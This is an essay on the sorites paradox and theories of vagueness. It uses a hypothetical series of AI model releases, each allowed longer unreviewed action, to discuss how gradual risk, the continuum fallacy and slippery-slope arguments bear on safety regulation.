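# Vagueness, the sorites paradox and risk that grows by small steps

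## Vague words and the argument of the heap

The sorites paradox, named after *soros*, the Greek word for heap, is a puzzle about words that have no sharp boundary. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap does not seem to make it one. Anyone who accepts both statements and applies the second repeatedly must conclude that a million grains are not a heap. The same reasoning works on "bald", "tall", "old" and "blue", and on phrases that matter in decisions about technology, such as "safe enough" and "too autonomous". In those decisions it can do practical harm, because if each small step past the last accepted case looks acceptable, a long run of steps can end at something nobody would have accepted at the outset.

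### Vagueness and its neighbors

A vague predicate is a describing word or phrase that has no evident sharp boundary and has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 meters in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again would not settle the question. Most words are vague. Oms and Zardini, in *An Introduction to the Sorites Paradox*, find vagueness in verbs such as "rain", since it is unclear how many droplets are needed, in "many", and even in prepositions, since there is no exact number of yards at which one building stops being "by" another.

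People also use "vague" to mean ambiguous, that is, having two or more meanings. "Child" can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a young person, and a speaker can clear up the ambiguity by stating which she meant. But even when "child" means a young person, some people are neither clearly children nor clearly not, and the speaker cannot make the word mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. She can announce that she will use it that way, but her listeners will take her to be departing from ordinary usage for a special purpose. Narrowing the word does not help much either, since "tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman" still has borderline cases.

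Generality is also different from vagueness. "Prime number" is general, since it covers infinitely many numbers, but it is precise. Russell (1923), in *Vagueness*, illustrated the difference with the sentence "This is a man", which is general because Brown, Jones or Robinson would each make it true, but also vague because there is no definite answer to whether some prehistoric specimens were men. Russell also saw that adding a middle category does not remove vagueness, because the penumbra, as he called the area around the clear cases, has blurred edges too. For example, twilight separates day from night, but nobody can name the second at which twilight begins.

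For questions of safety the confusion that matters most is with ordinary ignorance. People looking at a boy may be unable to tell whether he is obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and settle some of the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a relative borderline case, because it is borderline only relative to one means of finding out. An absolute borderline case would remain after every possible inquiry. Much of the doubt about whether an AI system is safe is of the relative kind, and more testing would shrink it. Vagueness is what would be left if the testers had every result in front of them and still could not tell whether the results added up to "safe enough". (One theory treats even this remainder as ignorance, of a line that exists but that no one can find.)

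### Tolerance

Vague predicates lead to paradox along a series because they appear to be tolerant, a term from Wright's *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975). A predicate is tolerant with respect to a scale if enough change along the scale would turn any case into a non-case, but some positive amount of change never affects whether the predicate applies. The scale could be number of grains for "heap" or degree of maturity for "child". One of Wright's examples measures growing up in heartbeats. Childhood ends, but nobody passes from it to adolescence between one heartbeat and the next.

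Russell and the logician Gottlob Frege regarded vagueness as a flaw that a better language would lack. Wright argued that many words would stop being useful without it. Someone told to pour out a heap of sand should not have to count grains, so a difference too small to notice at a casual look cannot determine whether something is a "heap". People learn color words from samples and then rely on memory, so whether something is red cannot depend on a difference in shade too slight to remember. "Child" and "adult" carry different rights and duties, and it would be unfair to base a large difference in duties on a tiny difference in maturity. Wright noted a sense of "artificiality and absurdity" where the law has to do so anyway, as with voting. "Safe enough to release" resembles "child" because the verdict has large consequences and so seems to need a similarly large difference to justify it.

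Wright distinguished between lacking a sharp boundary and being tolerant. Even if no single grain is decisive, it does not follow that every removal leaves a heap. Similarly, two neighboring countries may not agree on where their border runs, but that does not mean one more pace always keeps a traveler in the first country. Wright argued, however, that this comparison suits words whose users have simply neglected to decide where the line goes, whereas a sharp line is incompatible with the purposes of "heap" and "child". The rules for such words then give contradictory instructions when applied along a long enough series. Wright accepted this consequence and took it as a reason to doubt that speaking a language is a matter of following such rules at all.

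### The argument and its forms

Historians usually credit the paradox to Eubulides of Miletus, a philosopher of the Megarian school in the fourth century BC. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius lists The Sorites and The Bald Head among Eubulides' "dialectical arguments in an interrogatory form" (English text at Perseus, an online classics library).

Bobzien (2002), in *Chrysippus and the Epistemic Theory of Vagueness*, reconstructs the interrogation as a game in which the respondent may answer only yes or no to a series of questions (does one grain of wheat make a heap? do two? do three?). Switching from no to yes implies that one grain can make the difference, which seems absurd, but never switching means eventually denying that 10,000 grains make a heap, which is absurd too. Greek Sceptics used the puzzle to attack the Stoics and their claims to knowledge. The puzzle also circulated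 as an argument with premises and a conclusion. Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum*, preserves a version that starts from the premise that two are few and concludes, one number at a time, that ten are few.

Modern logicians write the argument as a chain of conditionals, that is, of "if … then" statements:

- One grain is not a heap.
- If one grain is not a heap, two grains are not a heap.
- If two grains are not a heap, three grains are not a heap.
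- And so on, as far as: if 9,999 grains are not a heap, 10,000 grains are not a heap.
- Therefore, 10,000 grains are not a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". It applies this rule 9,999 times.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) also gives a shorter form, in which one general premise replaces the chain. If F(n) means "n grains are not a heap", the premises are F(1) and "for every n, if F(n) then F(n + 1)", and the conclusion is that F(n) holds for every n. This is mathematical induction, which mathematicians use to prove things about all whole numbers.

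The short form makes it easy to see why objecting to the argument is awkward. Anyone who denies the general premise has to accept, by ordinary logic, that for some n, n grains are not a heap and n + 1 grains are. That is a boundary one grain wide, and "heap" seemed to have no such boundary. Competent speakers appear to be equally obliged to draw a line and not to draw one.

Three conditions have to hold, in the encyclopedia's account, before an argument counts as a sorites:

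1. There is a finite, ordered series of values on a scale that decides whether the predicate applies, such as heights for "tall" or ages for "old".
2. Neighboring values differ only slightly, or so little that nobody can tell them apart.
3. The predicate is true of the first value and false of the last.

A sequence of cases that meets these conditions is a sorites series. The conditions exclude some arguments that look similar. One is the warning that permitting one thing will lead people to permit the next, which is a prediction about behavior that events can confirm or refute. Another is a chain in which the predicate changes from link to link. Bobzien notes that the early Stoics used such chains to support their own doctrines and considered them sound, though they knew that sorites arguments were fallacious.

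### One hundred model releases

Suppose, to simplify greatly, that a developer releases 100 AI models one after another. All have the same access to a company's money, computers and customers, but they differ in how long they may act before a person reviews what they have done. Release 1 may act for one minute, and each later release may act for 13 percent longer than the one before, so release 2 gets about 68 seconds and release 100 gets about four months. Suppose also that everyone agrees that release 1 is safe enough to release and that release 100 is not.

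The argument then has 100 premises:

- Premise 1: Release 1 is safe enough to release.
- Premise 2: If release 1 is safe enough to release, so is release 2.
- Premise 3: If release 2 is safe enough to release, so is release 3.
- The premises continue in the same way up to premise 100: If release 99 is safe enough to release, so is release 100.
- Conclusion: Release 100 is safe enough to release.

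The general form keeps premise 1 and replaces the other 99 premises with one: for every n from 1 to 99, if release n is safe enough to release, so is release n + 1.

Each conditional is plausible. Release 57 may act for roughly sixteen hours without review and release 58 for roughly eighteen. An official who approved release 57 and blocked release 58 would have to explain how two more hours made a safe product unsafe, and the developer could fairly complain that the explanation was weak. If a critic objects that a 13 percent increase is too large to count as slight, the developer can spread the same range over 1,000 releases, which reduces each step to about 1.2 percent.

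The series also runs backwards, starting from the agreed fact that release 100 is not safe enough. By premise 100, if release 99 were safe enough, release 100 would be too, so release 99 is not safe enough. By premise 99, neither is release 98. After 99 such steps, the conclusion is that release 1, with its single minute of freedom, is not safe enough, and a developer who believed this would never release anything. Both directions use the same 99 conditionals and differ only in their starting point, so citing the conditionals to defend the next release is no more justified than citing them to condemn the first. This is some reason to distrust them as a group, however reasonable each looks alone.

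Kennedy observes in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* that a plain adjective such as "tall" is vague while its comparative is not. People who hesitate over whether Kim is tall can still agree that she is taller than Lee, even if the difference is 5 millimeters. Adding "enough" brings in a standard. The height of the ceiling, for example, determines whether someone is tall enough to reach it. Nothing comparable determines whether a model is safe enough to release, so people have to decide how much risk they will accept. Until they do, "safe enough" remains about as vague as "safe".

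Kennedy limits the point about comparatives to words that depend on a single scale, and is less sure that it holds for "clever" and "good". "Safe" is like those two words. Even "heap" depends on more than the number of grains, since, as Oms and Zardini remark, 100,000 grains in a row along the floor are not a heap. Philosophers get a tidy series by holding every other factor fixed, as the example of the 100 releases does. In practice, a model's safety depends on what it can do, what it has access to, how closely people watch it, how many people use it and how bad its worst mistakes would be. These can all change in one release, and some may improve while others get worse. It may then be unclear which of two neighboring models is safer, and so how to order them. Several changes, each slight on its own scale, may also add up to a substantial one.

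### The reasoning and the next step

An official who has approved release 57 and is now considering release 58 faces two questions. The first is a question of logic, which is what premise is false or what rule of inference has failed, given that the argument's conclusion is false. The second is what to do about release 58.

Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, filled several scrolls with work on the paradox but probably had no logical solution to it, and Bobzien finds no evidence that he thought he had one. He advised the respondent in the game to fall silent while the cases were still clear, some way before the obscure ones began. Cicero's account compares this to a charioteer pulling up his horses before a precipice. On Bobzien's reading, the precipice is the absurdity of agreeing to an evident falsehood, and the image does not support the idea of a hidden line between the last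 true answer and the first false one. In a translation of Cicero on the EpicureanFriends forum, the Sceptic Carneades replies that the Stoic may rest, or even snore, but someone will wake him and ask about the number after the one at which he stopped.

The official cannot fall silent in quite this way, because release 58 stays off the market while she delays, which has the same effect as a no. Learning that the case is borderline does not help her much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a ferry owner who admits that his boat is a borderline case of "seaworthy" admits that he does not know it to be seaworthy. That limits what he may tell his passengers. Whether the ferry should sail also depends on how many people would drown if it sank and what they would lose by waiting for another boat, and a theory of vague words does not help answer either question.

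## Where the argument goes wrong: the rival theories

The argument about the 100 releases assumes that if release n is safe enough, then so is release n + 1. This general premise cannot be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the logician George Boolos with a quick way to show this. A premise that covers every step also implies that if the first case is safe enough, so is the last, and nobody would accept that a model is safe enough acting for four months just because it is safe enough acting for one minute. But denying the premise seems to require a sharp boundary, where one release is safe enough and the next is not.

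Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, argued that identifying the false premise does not solve the paradox. A solution should also explain why nobody can say which step fails, why people found tolerance attractive, how there can be borderline cases if tolerance is false, and whether the idea that similar cases deserve the same verdict is partly right. The rival theories differ in which of these they explain well, and in most, explaining one makes another harder to explain.

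### A boundary nobody can find

Epistemicists accept that there is a sharp boundary. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), holds that at some point the loss of a single grain ends the heap, although nobody can know which grain. Suppose release 57 is the last one that is safe enough. Then premise 58, which leads from release 57 to release 58, is false, and the other 99 premises are true. (The later conditionals count as true in ordinary logic because their "if" parts are false.) On this view, as Wright (1995) describes it in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, vagueness is only ignorance, and the familiar image of a blurred region between the red and the non-red is a mistake.

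Williamson explains the ignorance by the difference between knowing something and being right by luck. Suppose release 57 is the last one that is safe enough, and an official judges it safe enough. She cannot reliably detect a difference of one step, so she would have said the same about release 58 and been wrong. She was right about release 57 by luck, so she did not know it was safe enough. The general rule, called a margin-for-error principle, is that if someone knows that release n is safe enough, then release n + 1 is safe enough too.

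The principle closely resembles tolerance, so an epistemicist can say that people accept tolerance because they confuse the two. But the principle does not lead to the paradox. If the official knows that release 40 is safe enough, then release 41 is safe enough. But she may not know that it is, and without that knowledge she cannot apply the principle again to reach release 42. She could do so if she knew that she knew that release 40 is safe enough, but each further layer of knowledge needs its own margin.

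It is harder to explain why the line would fall at 57 and not at 58. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on how all the speakers of a language are disposed to use the word, in a way as unpredictable as the weather months ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the formula linking use to boundaries must be unknowable, since people could test a proposed formula only by checking whether it gave the right boundaries. If usage leaves a case evenly balanced, Williamson treats falsehood as the default. "Release 57 is safe enough" would then be false, but so would "release 57 is dangerous", so the default is not an argument for caution.

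Other critics attack the account of ignorance. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that some inexact knowledge does not obey margin-for-error principles, because the quantity has the same value in every nearby case where the person might have gone wrong. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, argue that some forms of vagueness do not fit the model of inexact knowledge at all.

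Philosophers also dispute whether people treat the boundary as an unknown fact. An epistemicist can argue that if release 1 is safe enough and release 100 is not, someone who bets against the boundary at each of the 99 steps must lose exactly one bet. The probabilities she assigns to the boundary being at each step should therefore add up to 1, or about 1 percent each on average. On this view, the paradox comes from rounding each of them down to zero. The philosopher Nicholas Smith objects that nobody can even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, and Hartry Field objects that no rational person fears having just crossed into old age. If there were a hidden fact, such guesses and fears ought to make sense.

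### Some step, but no particular step

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning that speakers could repair in many different ways. On this theory, called supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. Fine compared a vague sentence to "an unfinished picture, with marginal notes for completion".

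Suppose the admissible sharpenings of "safe enough" put the last safe release anywhere from number 40 to number 69, which gives 30 sharpenings. "Release 57 is safe enough" is true on 13 of them and false on 17, so it is neither true nor false. "If release 57 is safe enough, so is release 58" is false only on the sharpening that makes release 57 the last safe one, so it too is neither true nor false. The same is true of each of the 30 conditionals from release 40 to release 70. But the general premise is false on all 30 sharpenings, each time because of a different step, so it is false. "Some step crosses the line" is true, though it is not true of any particular step that it crosses the line.

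Fine looked at all the sharpenings together because borderline statements have logical connections with one another. If a blob is on the border of pink and red and is also borderline small, "it is pink and small" seems indefinite, but "it is pink and red" seems false, because no sharpening makes it both. Similarly, "release 58 is safe enough but release 57 is not" is false on every sharpening, as it should be, since release 58 differs only in acting for longer without review.

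Fine suggested two reasons why tolerance tempts people. The first is that any particular number looks arbitrary as the place where tolerance fails. This is not specific to vagueness, because naming the exact number of straws that breaks a camel's back would also seem arbitrary. The second is that the failing step shifts from one sharpening to the next, so anyone looking for a step that fails on every sharpening finds none.

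Supervaluationism uses "some" and "or" in a strange way. Normally, if some step crosses the line, it makes sense to ask which one. A supervaluationist says that some step does but denies that any sharp threshold exists, and critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy question whether the first claim is sincere. Some ordinary rules of proof, including proof by contradiction, also fail once the language contains a word for "definitely".

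Subvaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on at least one sharpening, rather than on all of them. All 99 conditionals are then true, and so is "release 1 is safe enough", but "release 100 is safe enough" is still false. They therefore have to reject modus ponens. They also have to accept, of a borderline release, both that it is safe enough and that it is not.

### Truth that drains away

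Degree theorists let truth take any value from 0, for completely false, to 1, for completely true. The standard version uses rules from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. A conditional is completely true if its second part is at least as true as its first. Otherwise it loses exactly as much truth as separates the two parts:

truth of "if A then B" = 1 − (truth of A − truth of B)

Suppose the developer spreads the range from one minute to four months over 1,001 releases, and that "release n is safe enough" falls evenly from 1 at the first release to 0 at the last. Neighbors then differ by 0.001, so each of the 1,000 conditionals is true to degree 0.999. Modus ponens guarantees only this much about its conclusion:

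truth of B ≥ truth of A + truth of "if A then B" − 1

The first inference starts from 1 and guarantees 1 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.999. The second guarantees 0.999 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.998. Each inference lowers the guarantee by 0.001, so it falls to 0.5 after 500 inferences and to 0 after 1,000.

This is harder to see in the short form of the argument. Under the usual rule, a general statement is as true as its least true instance, so the general premise also has degree 0.999. The argument then seems to rest on one completely true premise and one nearly true premise, and readers can easily forget that it uses the second 1,000 times.

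Degree theorists disagree about where the sorites argument fails. If validity means preserving complete truth, the argument is valid, but its conditionals are not completely true. Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that a valid argument should never have a conclusion less true than its least true premise. The argument is invalid by that standard, since its least true premise has degree 0.999 and its conclusion has degree 0. On both accounts, tolerance appealed to people because each conditional is so nearly true that they don't notice the difference.

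This is probably the most natural picture of gradual risk, but its logic makes some statements partly true that should be plainly false. In the Łukasiewicz example, release 501 is safe enough to degree 0.5 and release 502 to degree 0.499. Degree theorists usually give an "and" statement the value of its less true part, so "release 502 is safe enough but release 501 is not" has degree 0.499. It should be plainly false, because release 502 is the riskier of the two. This is the same point Fine made about pink and red. Dorothy Edgington's version of the theory avoids the usual rules for "and" and "or" and keeps classical logic, but in her version the truth of a compound statement no longer depends only on the degrees of its parts.

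A degree theorist also has to explain why the value is 0.499 and not 0.498. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected that infinitely many sharp divisions are no better than one, since "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A degree theorist could answer that a polygon does become a better model of a circle as it gains more straight sides. Even so, anyone who uses these numbers assumes that any two releases can be ranked, which may not be true of real models.

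### A boundary that moves

Contextualists think that the boundary of a vague word moves when a person looks for it, much as the horizon moves when someone walks toward it, and that it never lies between the two cases the person is comparing.

Hans Kamp, who started this line of work in 1981, held that accepting one statement changes the context in which people judge the next. Once the official accepts that release 57 is safe enough, that acceptance becomes part of the context for release 58, so the conditional linking them is true. Each of the 99 conditionals is true in its own context, but the general premise is false because no single context can hold all of them together with the agreed facts about releases 1 and 100. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this requires an unusual meaning for "every", on which a general statement can be false even though all its instances are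 true.

Diana Raffman added a psychological account in 1994. Suppose the official approves releases one after another and then rejects release 64. Having changed her mind, she would now also reject releases 61 to 63, which she accepted a few minutes ago. Releases 63 and 64 get the same verdict as each other both before and after the change, so she never draws a line between them. (Raffman and two psychologists later confirmed the pattern in an experiment.) In conversation she can take back the earlier verdicts without consequence. If releases 61 to 63 are already with customers, she has to either recall three products or accept a line that she does not believe in.

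Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, argued that the boundary moves with people's purposes. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard treats two trees of nearly the same height as equally tall, because telling them apart isn't worth the effort. The trees are the same for present purposes, so the conditional "if one is tall, so is the other" is true while she is considering them. Graff kept classical logic and a sharp boundary, but the boundary never falls between the cases the speaker is considering. If this is right, an official who finds releases 57 and 58 "the same" may be reporting her wish for a quick review rather than a finding about safety. Stewart Shapiro gives speakers more freedom. On his account, a competent speaker may call a borderline case either way, and the call is correct if her audience accepts it.

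*An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (Tzouvaras, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody watches anything without interruption. While a person is watching a slowly changing object, it never seems to her to pass from heap to non-heap. If her verdict changes, it changes during a gap in her watching. Statements about the object have no truth value for her during these gaps, and the resulting logic is an existing one with three truth values.

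The main objection to contextualism is that the paradox does not need anyone to judge the cases in order. Jason Stanley pointed out that a speaker can say "if that is a heap then that is too, and if that is, then that is", which uses "heap" once and seems to fix its meaning for the whole chain. Raffman replied that the standard for "big" shifts in "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", even though the word occurs only once. Sainsbury suggested presenting the premises in random order, so that similar cases do not come up one after the other and nobody feels pressure to adjust. Some sorites arguments also involve numbers too large for anyone to think about, so a shift in a thinker's context cannot be what is wrong with them.

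Raffman later developed a different view, the multiple range theory, on which a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even within one context. In a series of ballerinas' ages running down from 60, a speaker can stop applying "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5 without making a mistake. Each way of using the word has a last case, so the general premise is false on each of them. People accept the premise because they confuse it with the true claim that any choice to treat two neighbors differently is arbitrary.

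### Steps that do not chain

Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2012), in *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, keep both tolerance and modus ponens, and give up the assumption that good inferences always add up to a good argument. They imagine a person who first draws a sharp line as best she can and then has permission to adjust it. Suppose the official draws her line after release 57, and that each release closely resembles only its immediate neighbors. Two further standards follow:

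- A release is strictly safe enough if it and its neighbors are all on the safe side of the line. Releases 1 to 56 meet this standard.
- A release is tolerantly safe enough if it or at least one neighbor is on the safe side. Releases 1 to 58 meet this standard.

Releases 57 and 58 are the borderline cases. They are tolerantly safe enough and also tolerantly not safe enough. On the definition that Cobreros and colleagues prefer, an inference is good if strictly true premises guarantee a conclusion that is at least tolerantly true. So if release 56 is strictly safe enough, it follows that release 57, and even release 58, is tolerantly safe enough. But the official's next inference needs a strictly true premise, and she cannot use a conclusion that is only tolerantly true, so it does not follow that release 59 is safe enough.

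The same thing happens if she writes out the 99 conditionals as premises. The three that lead from release 56 to release 59 are only tolerantly true, and premises have to be strictly true. Tolerance seemed right because it is true by the weaker, tolerant standard.

Although this logic restricts chaining, which every long proof in mathematics depends on, mathematicians can still chain most of their results. Cobreros and colleagues prove that the logic coincides with classical logic for statements that do not involve similarity or identity. They also argue that people who meet a sorites series reason this way, accepting each step and refusing the conclusion. In *Vagueness, truth and permissive consequence*, Cobreros, Egré and colleagues later apply the same logic to paradoxes of self-reference, which makes it look less like a repair invented for one puzzle.

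### Denying the first premise

In 1979 Peter Unger accepted both tolerance and the logic, and concluded that there are no heaps. On his view, the version that starts from "one grain is not a heap" is a sound argument, and the version that starts from "10,000 grains are a heap" has a false first premise. For the releases, this means release 1 was never safe enough.

Unger did not treat this as a reason for caution, and it would be a poor one. By the same reasoning, "rich" and "poor" both apply to nobody, and if nothing is "safe enough", nothing should count as "dangerous" either. Unger granted that it is useful to talk as if there were children, so the official would still need some way to decide which releases to talk about as if they were safe enough. Few philosophers have accepted the view, because it implies that a great many ordinary words apply to nothing.

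### The edges of the borderline zone

Several of these theories put a zone of borderline cases between the clear cases and the clear non-cases. In the supervaluationist example, the zone runs from release 41 to release 69. But "clearly safe enough" seems as tolerant as "safe enough", and it is just as hard to believe that release 40 is clearly safe enough and release 41 is not. The zone replaces one unwelcome boundary with two, and dividing it again only adds more. This problem is called higher-order vagueness, meaning that there are borderline cases of borderline cases.

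Fine answered the problem in 1975 by saying that "admissible" is vague too, so the theory needs sets of sharpenings, sets of those sets, and so on. He conceded that we seem to have no intuitions beyond the second or third order. Degree theorists face the same question at the boundary between complete truth and something slightly less. Cobreros and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the first order, because it assumes a precise answer to which cases are similar.

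Epistemicists have less trouble here because they never introduced a third category. If release 57 is the last safe one, the official can know that releases are safe enough only up to release 56 at most, and she can know that she knows this only up to release 55 at most. So "clearly" also has a hidden boundary, for the same reason that "safe enough" does.

Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness exists. Raffman observes that people do not usually talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people do not often say "a million million" either, but the phrase still means something.

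Fine has since given up the idea that any case is borderline in itself. On his 2020 view, a person led along the series must suspend judgment somewhere, but not about any specific release. This removes the edges of the borderline zone but requires a weaker logic. Williamson objects that this logic rules out even more of the harmless inferences than intuitionistic logic does, which some philosophers already use to deny the general premise without asserting that there is a boundary.

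A regulator faces this problem in practice when she uses green, amber and red ratings. Amber lets her avoid going directly from yes to no, but developers can now dispute two lines, arguing at each that the next release is hardly different.

### What follows for release 58

Epistemicists, supervaluationists, many degree theorists and Raffman in her later theory accept the inference from "each step is fine" to "the whole series is fine". They agree that if every step preserved safety, release 100 would be safe enough, but they deny that every step does. The theorists who grant the steps one at a time but refuse to combine them are Kamp, Machina, the subvaluationists, and Cobreros and colleagues.

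Both groups reject the reasoning that a developer would be more likely to use, that the series must be fine because nobody can point to a bad step. All of them explain how a series can go wrong even though no one can identify the step where it does.

There are exceptions. Unger accepts both the steps and the chaining, and avoids the conclusion only by denying that the first release was safe enough. Michael Dummett concluded in 1975 that vague words people apply by how things look are incoherent, and on that view the argument may contain no mistake. Frege and Russell held that logic does not apply to vague words, so neither this argument nor any argument for stopping proves anything. None of these positions gives the developer a sound argument for release 100.

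| Theory | What fails in the argument | What an approval of release 57 means for release 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One conditional, and nobody can know which | Release 58 is probably on the same side of the line, with a small chance at each step that it is not |
| Supervaluationism | The general premise, though no single conditional is false | If both are borderline, the meaning of the words leaves both open |
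| Degree theories | Conditionals slightly short of true, or the chaining of them | "Safe enough" is slightly less true of release 58, and the losses add up |
| Contextualism | The conditionals do not all hold in one context | The two get the same verdict when she compares them, but a later look may reverse both |
| Multiple range theory | The general premise, on every permitted use of the word | In the borderline region she may stop or go on, and neither is a mistake |
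| Strict-tolerant logic | The chaining of steps | Release 58 inherits a weaker approval, and only if release 57 met the strict standard |
| Nihilism | The first premise | Nothing, since release 57 was not safe enough either |

The theories also disagree about what attitude she should take to a borderline release. An epistemicist would have her treat its status as an unknown fact and assign some probability to its being past the line. A degree theorist thinks there is nothing further to find out, so "half true" is not a probability, and a release that is safe enough to degree 0.5 is not a gamble with an even chance of being perfectly safe.

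An argument in the University of Leeds' *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries* shows how much depends on this. Suppose that under ideal conditions, with all the evidence in, people would know that a release was safe enough if it was. Suppose also that nobody can know this about a borderline release. Then under ideal conditions no borderline release is safe enough. A cautious regulator might like that result, but the same reasoning would also show that no borderline release is dangerous.

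The chance that release 58 will cause an accident is the same on all of these theories, because it does not depend on the meaning of "safe". But the official can change the question. The legal philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson makes this point about judges in drunk-driving cases. In a borderline case, a judge is no better placed than anyone else to say whether it is drunk driving, but she may be better placed to say whether the court should count it as drunk driving, since she knows more about what the legislators were trying to achieve. Similarly, the official can ask whether to count release 58 as safe enough, and she can answer by looking at what the approval is for and what would follow from it, without first finding where "safe" stops applying.

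## The mistake of concluding that no line can be drawn

An official who decides whether release 58 is safe enough can expect the developer to object. The developer may argue that if nobody can say where safe models end and unsafe ones begin, there is no real difference between them, or at least the official has no right to enforce one. Both arguments commit the continuum fallacy, which is to infer from the lack of a sharp boundary that there is no real difference, or that nobody may draw a line.

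### Day and night

Edmund Burke conceded in 1770 that no one could draw a stroke between day and night, but added that light and darkness are "upon the whole tolerably distinguishable". This answers the first protest, which draws a conclusion about noon and midnight from a premise about neighboring moments. One second of dusk makes no visible difference, but several thousand seconds do, and sunlight at noon is hundreds of thousands of times as bright as the light of a full moon. The developer also admitted a difference at the start by agreeing that release 1 is safe enough and release 100 is not.

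The second protest is harder to answer because its premise is often true. English common law defined burglary as breaking into a house at night, so judges needed to know when night began. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century legal writer, reported that it was not yet night if there was enough daylight to make out a man's face. Moonlight did not count, since otherwise many midnight burglars would have escaped. In the nineteenth century Parliament replaced this test with fixed hours, from nine in the evening to six in the morning all year round.

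Nine o'clock is arbitrary in the sense that the reasons for having a line do not favor it over ten past nine. Noon would be arbitrary in a worse sense, since no reason supports it at all. The developer argues as if the first sense implied the second. Reasons can limit a line to a range without picking out a point in it, so someone still has to choose the point.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made this argument in *Louisville Gas v. Coleman* (1928), in which a gas company challenged a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages because it exempted loans that fell due within five years. Holmes wrote that once the law distinguishes between extremes such as night and day, or childhood and maturity, someone has to fix a point between them, or successive decisions have to establish one gradually. The point will seem arbitrary when looked at alone, and one slightly to either side would do nearly as well.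 Holmes thought judges should still accept the legislature's choice unless it was "very wide of any reasonable mark".

The majority struck the tax down over Holmes's dissent, mainly because it saw no good connection between the length of a loan and a tax for recording it, rather than because the line fell at five years instead of four. Holmes's point about day and night does not address that objection, because it assumes that the difference between the extremes matters. A developer who asks why the limit is sixteen hours without review rather than eighteen can be given Holmes's answer, but one who asks why hours without review matter at all should be given evidence that they do.

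### Mistaking the line for the danger

The opposite mistake is to think that danger begins exactly at the chosen line. Many US states require drivers to use headlights from half an hour after sunset. A driver who thinks she is as safe without them 29 minutes after sunset as she was at noon is wrong, because visibility gets worse before the rule takes effect.

Suppose the official sets the limit at release 57. A company that stops monitoring release 57 because it is "under the limit" mistakes the limit for the point where danger begins. So does a critic who says the limit was wrong because release 58 has harmed nobody. The official was deciding how much risk to accept, not predicting an accident at release 58. If risk rises gradually, harmless releases just past the limit are to be expected.

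Some dangers do have a natural threshold. A nuclear chain reaction sustains itself above a critical mass and dies out below it, so a limit on the mass of plutonium in one place can correspond to a real change in the danger. But physicists know about this threshold from measurement, and a legal limit is not in itself evidence that the danger jumps at that point. If the danger does jump somewhere, the limit may well be on the wrong side of the jump.

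### Slippery slopes

In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer distinguished slippery-slope arguments from the continuum fallacy, though people often dismiss them as another version of it. Someone who makes a slippery-slope argument grants that the case now up for decision, which Schauer called the instant case, is acceptable taken alone. She claims that allowing it will make people more likely to allow a later, unacceptable case, which he called the danger case.

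If the sorites argument were sound, release 100 would be safe enough. Someone making the slippery-slope argument assumes that release 100 isn't safe enough and predicts that it will be approved anyway. They could make that prediction even if they believed there was a sharp boundary after release 57, because officials might gradually approve releases past a boundary they can see.

Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), asked how one decision could make another more likely. The first decision can lower the cost of the second. A city may install street cameras only to watch for crimes in progress, but once it has paid for the cameras and wiring, storing the pictures and adding face recognition is much cheaper than starting from scratch. People may also infer that something is right because a law allows it. Or they may accept a series of changes because each seems too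 small to fight, though they would have fought the whole change if it had been made all at once. This last mechanism is the closest to the sorites, but it is still a claim about how voters and officials behave.

A prediction of this kind is only as good as its mechanism and its numbers. What should count against approving release 58 is the extra risk it brings:

extra expected harm = (chance of the danger case if she approves − chance if she refuses) × harm of the danger case

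If approving release 58 raises the chance that something like release 100 eventually reaches customers from 10 percent to 15 percent, she should count only the 5-point increase against the approval, because the other 10 points were there anyway. If the harm is large enough, those 5 points can outweigh everything gained from release 58. But a long chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, all five happen only about 33 percent of the time.

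The warning's credibility also depends on the details of the institution. If approving release 58 lets the company dismiss the people who used to review its models' work, refusing release 70 will be harder than refusing release 58 would have been, and the warning is fairly credible. It is less credible if approvals expire each year and the company must keep its reviewers. Schauer also noted that the other side can usually describe a slope running the opposite way. The developer can warn that an official who blocks release 58 will soon block 57 and then 56. Someone choosing between the two warnings cannot rely on logic and has to look at which way officials have tended to move.

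### A bill to ban superintelligence

Legislators can ban superintelligence without settling every borderline case. A pocket calculator is not superintelligent, and a system that outdid the best human experts at every mental task would be. Legislators should still give people whose systems fall between the two some idea of how the law applies to them. Some people argue that nobody can regulate superintelligence, artificial general intelligence or "dangerous capabilities" because nobody can define them. If "define" means "give a boundary with no borderline cases", this is the second form of the continuum fallacy, and the same argument would rule out laws against reckless driving, which also has borderline cases.

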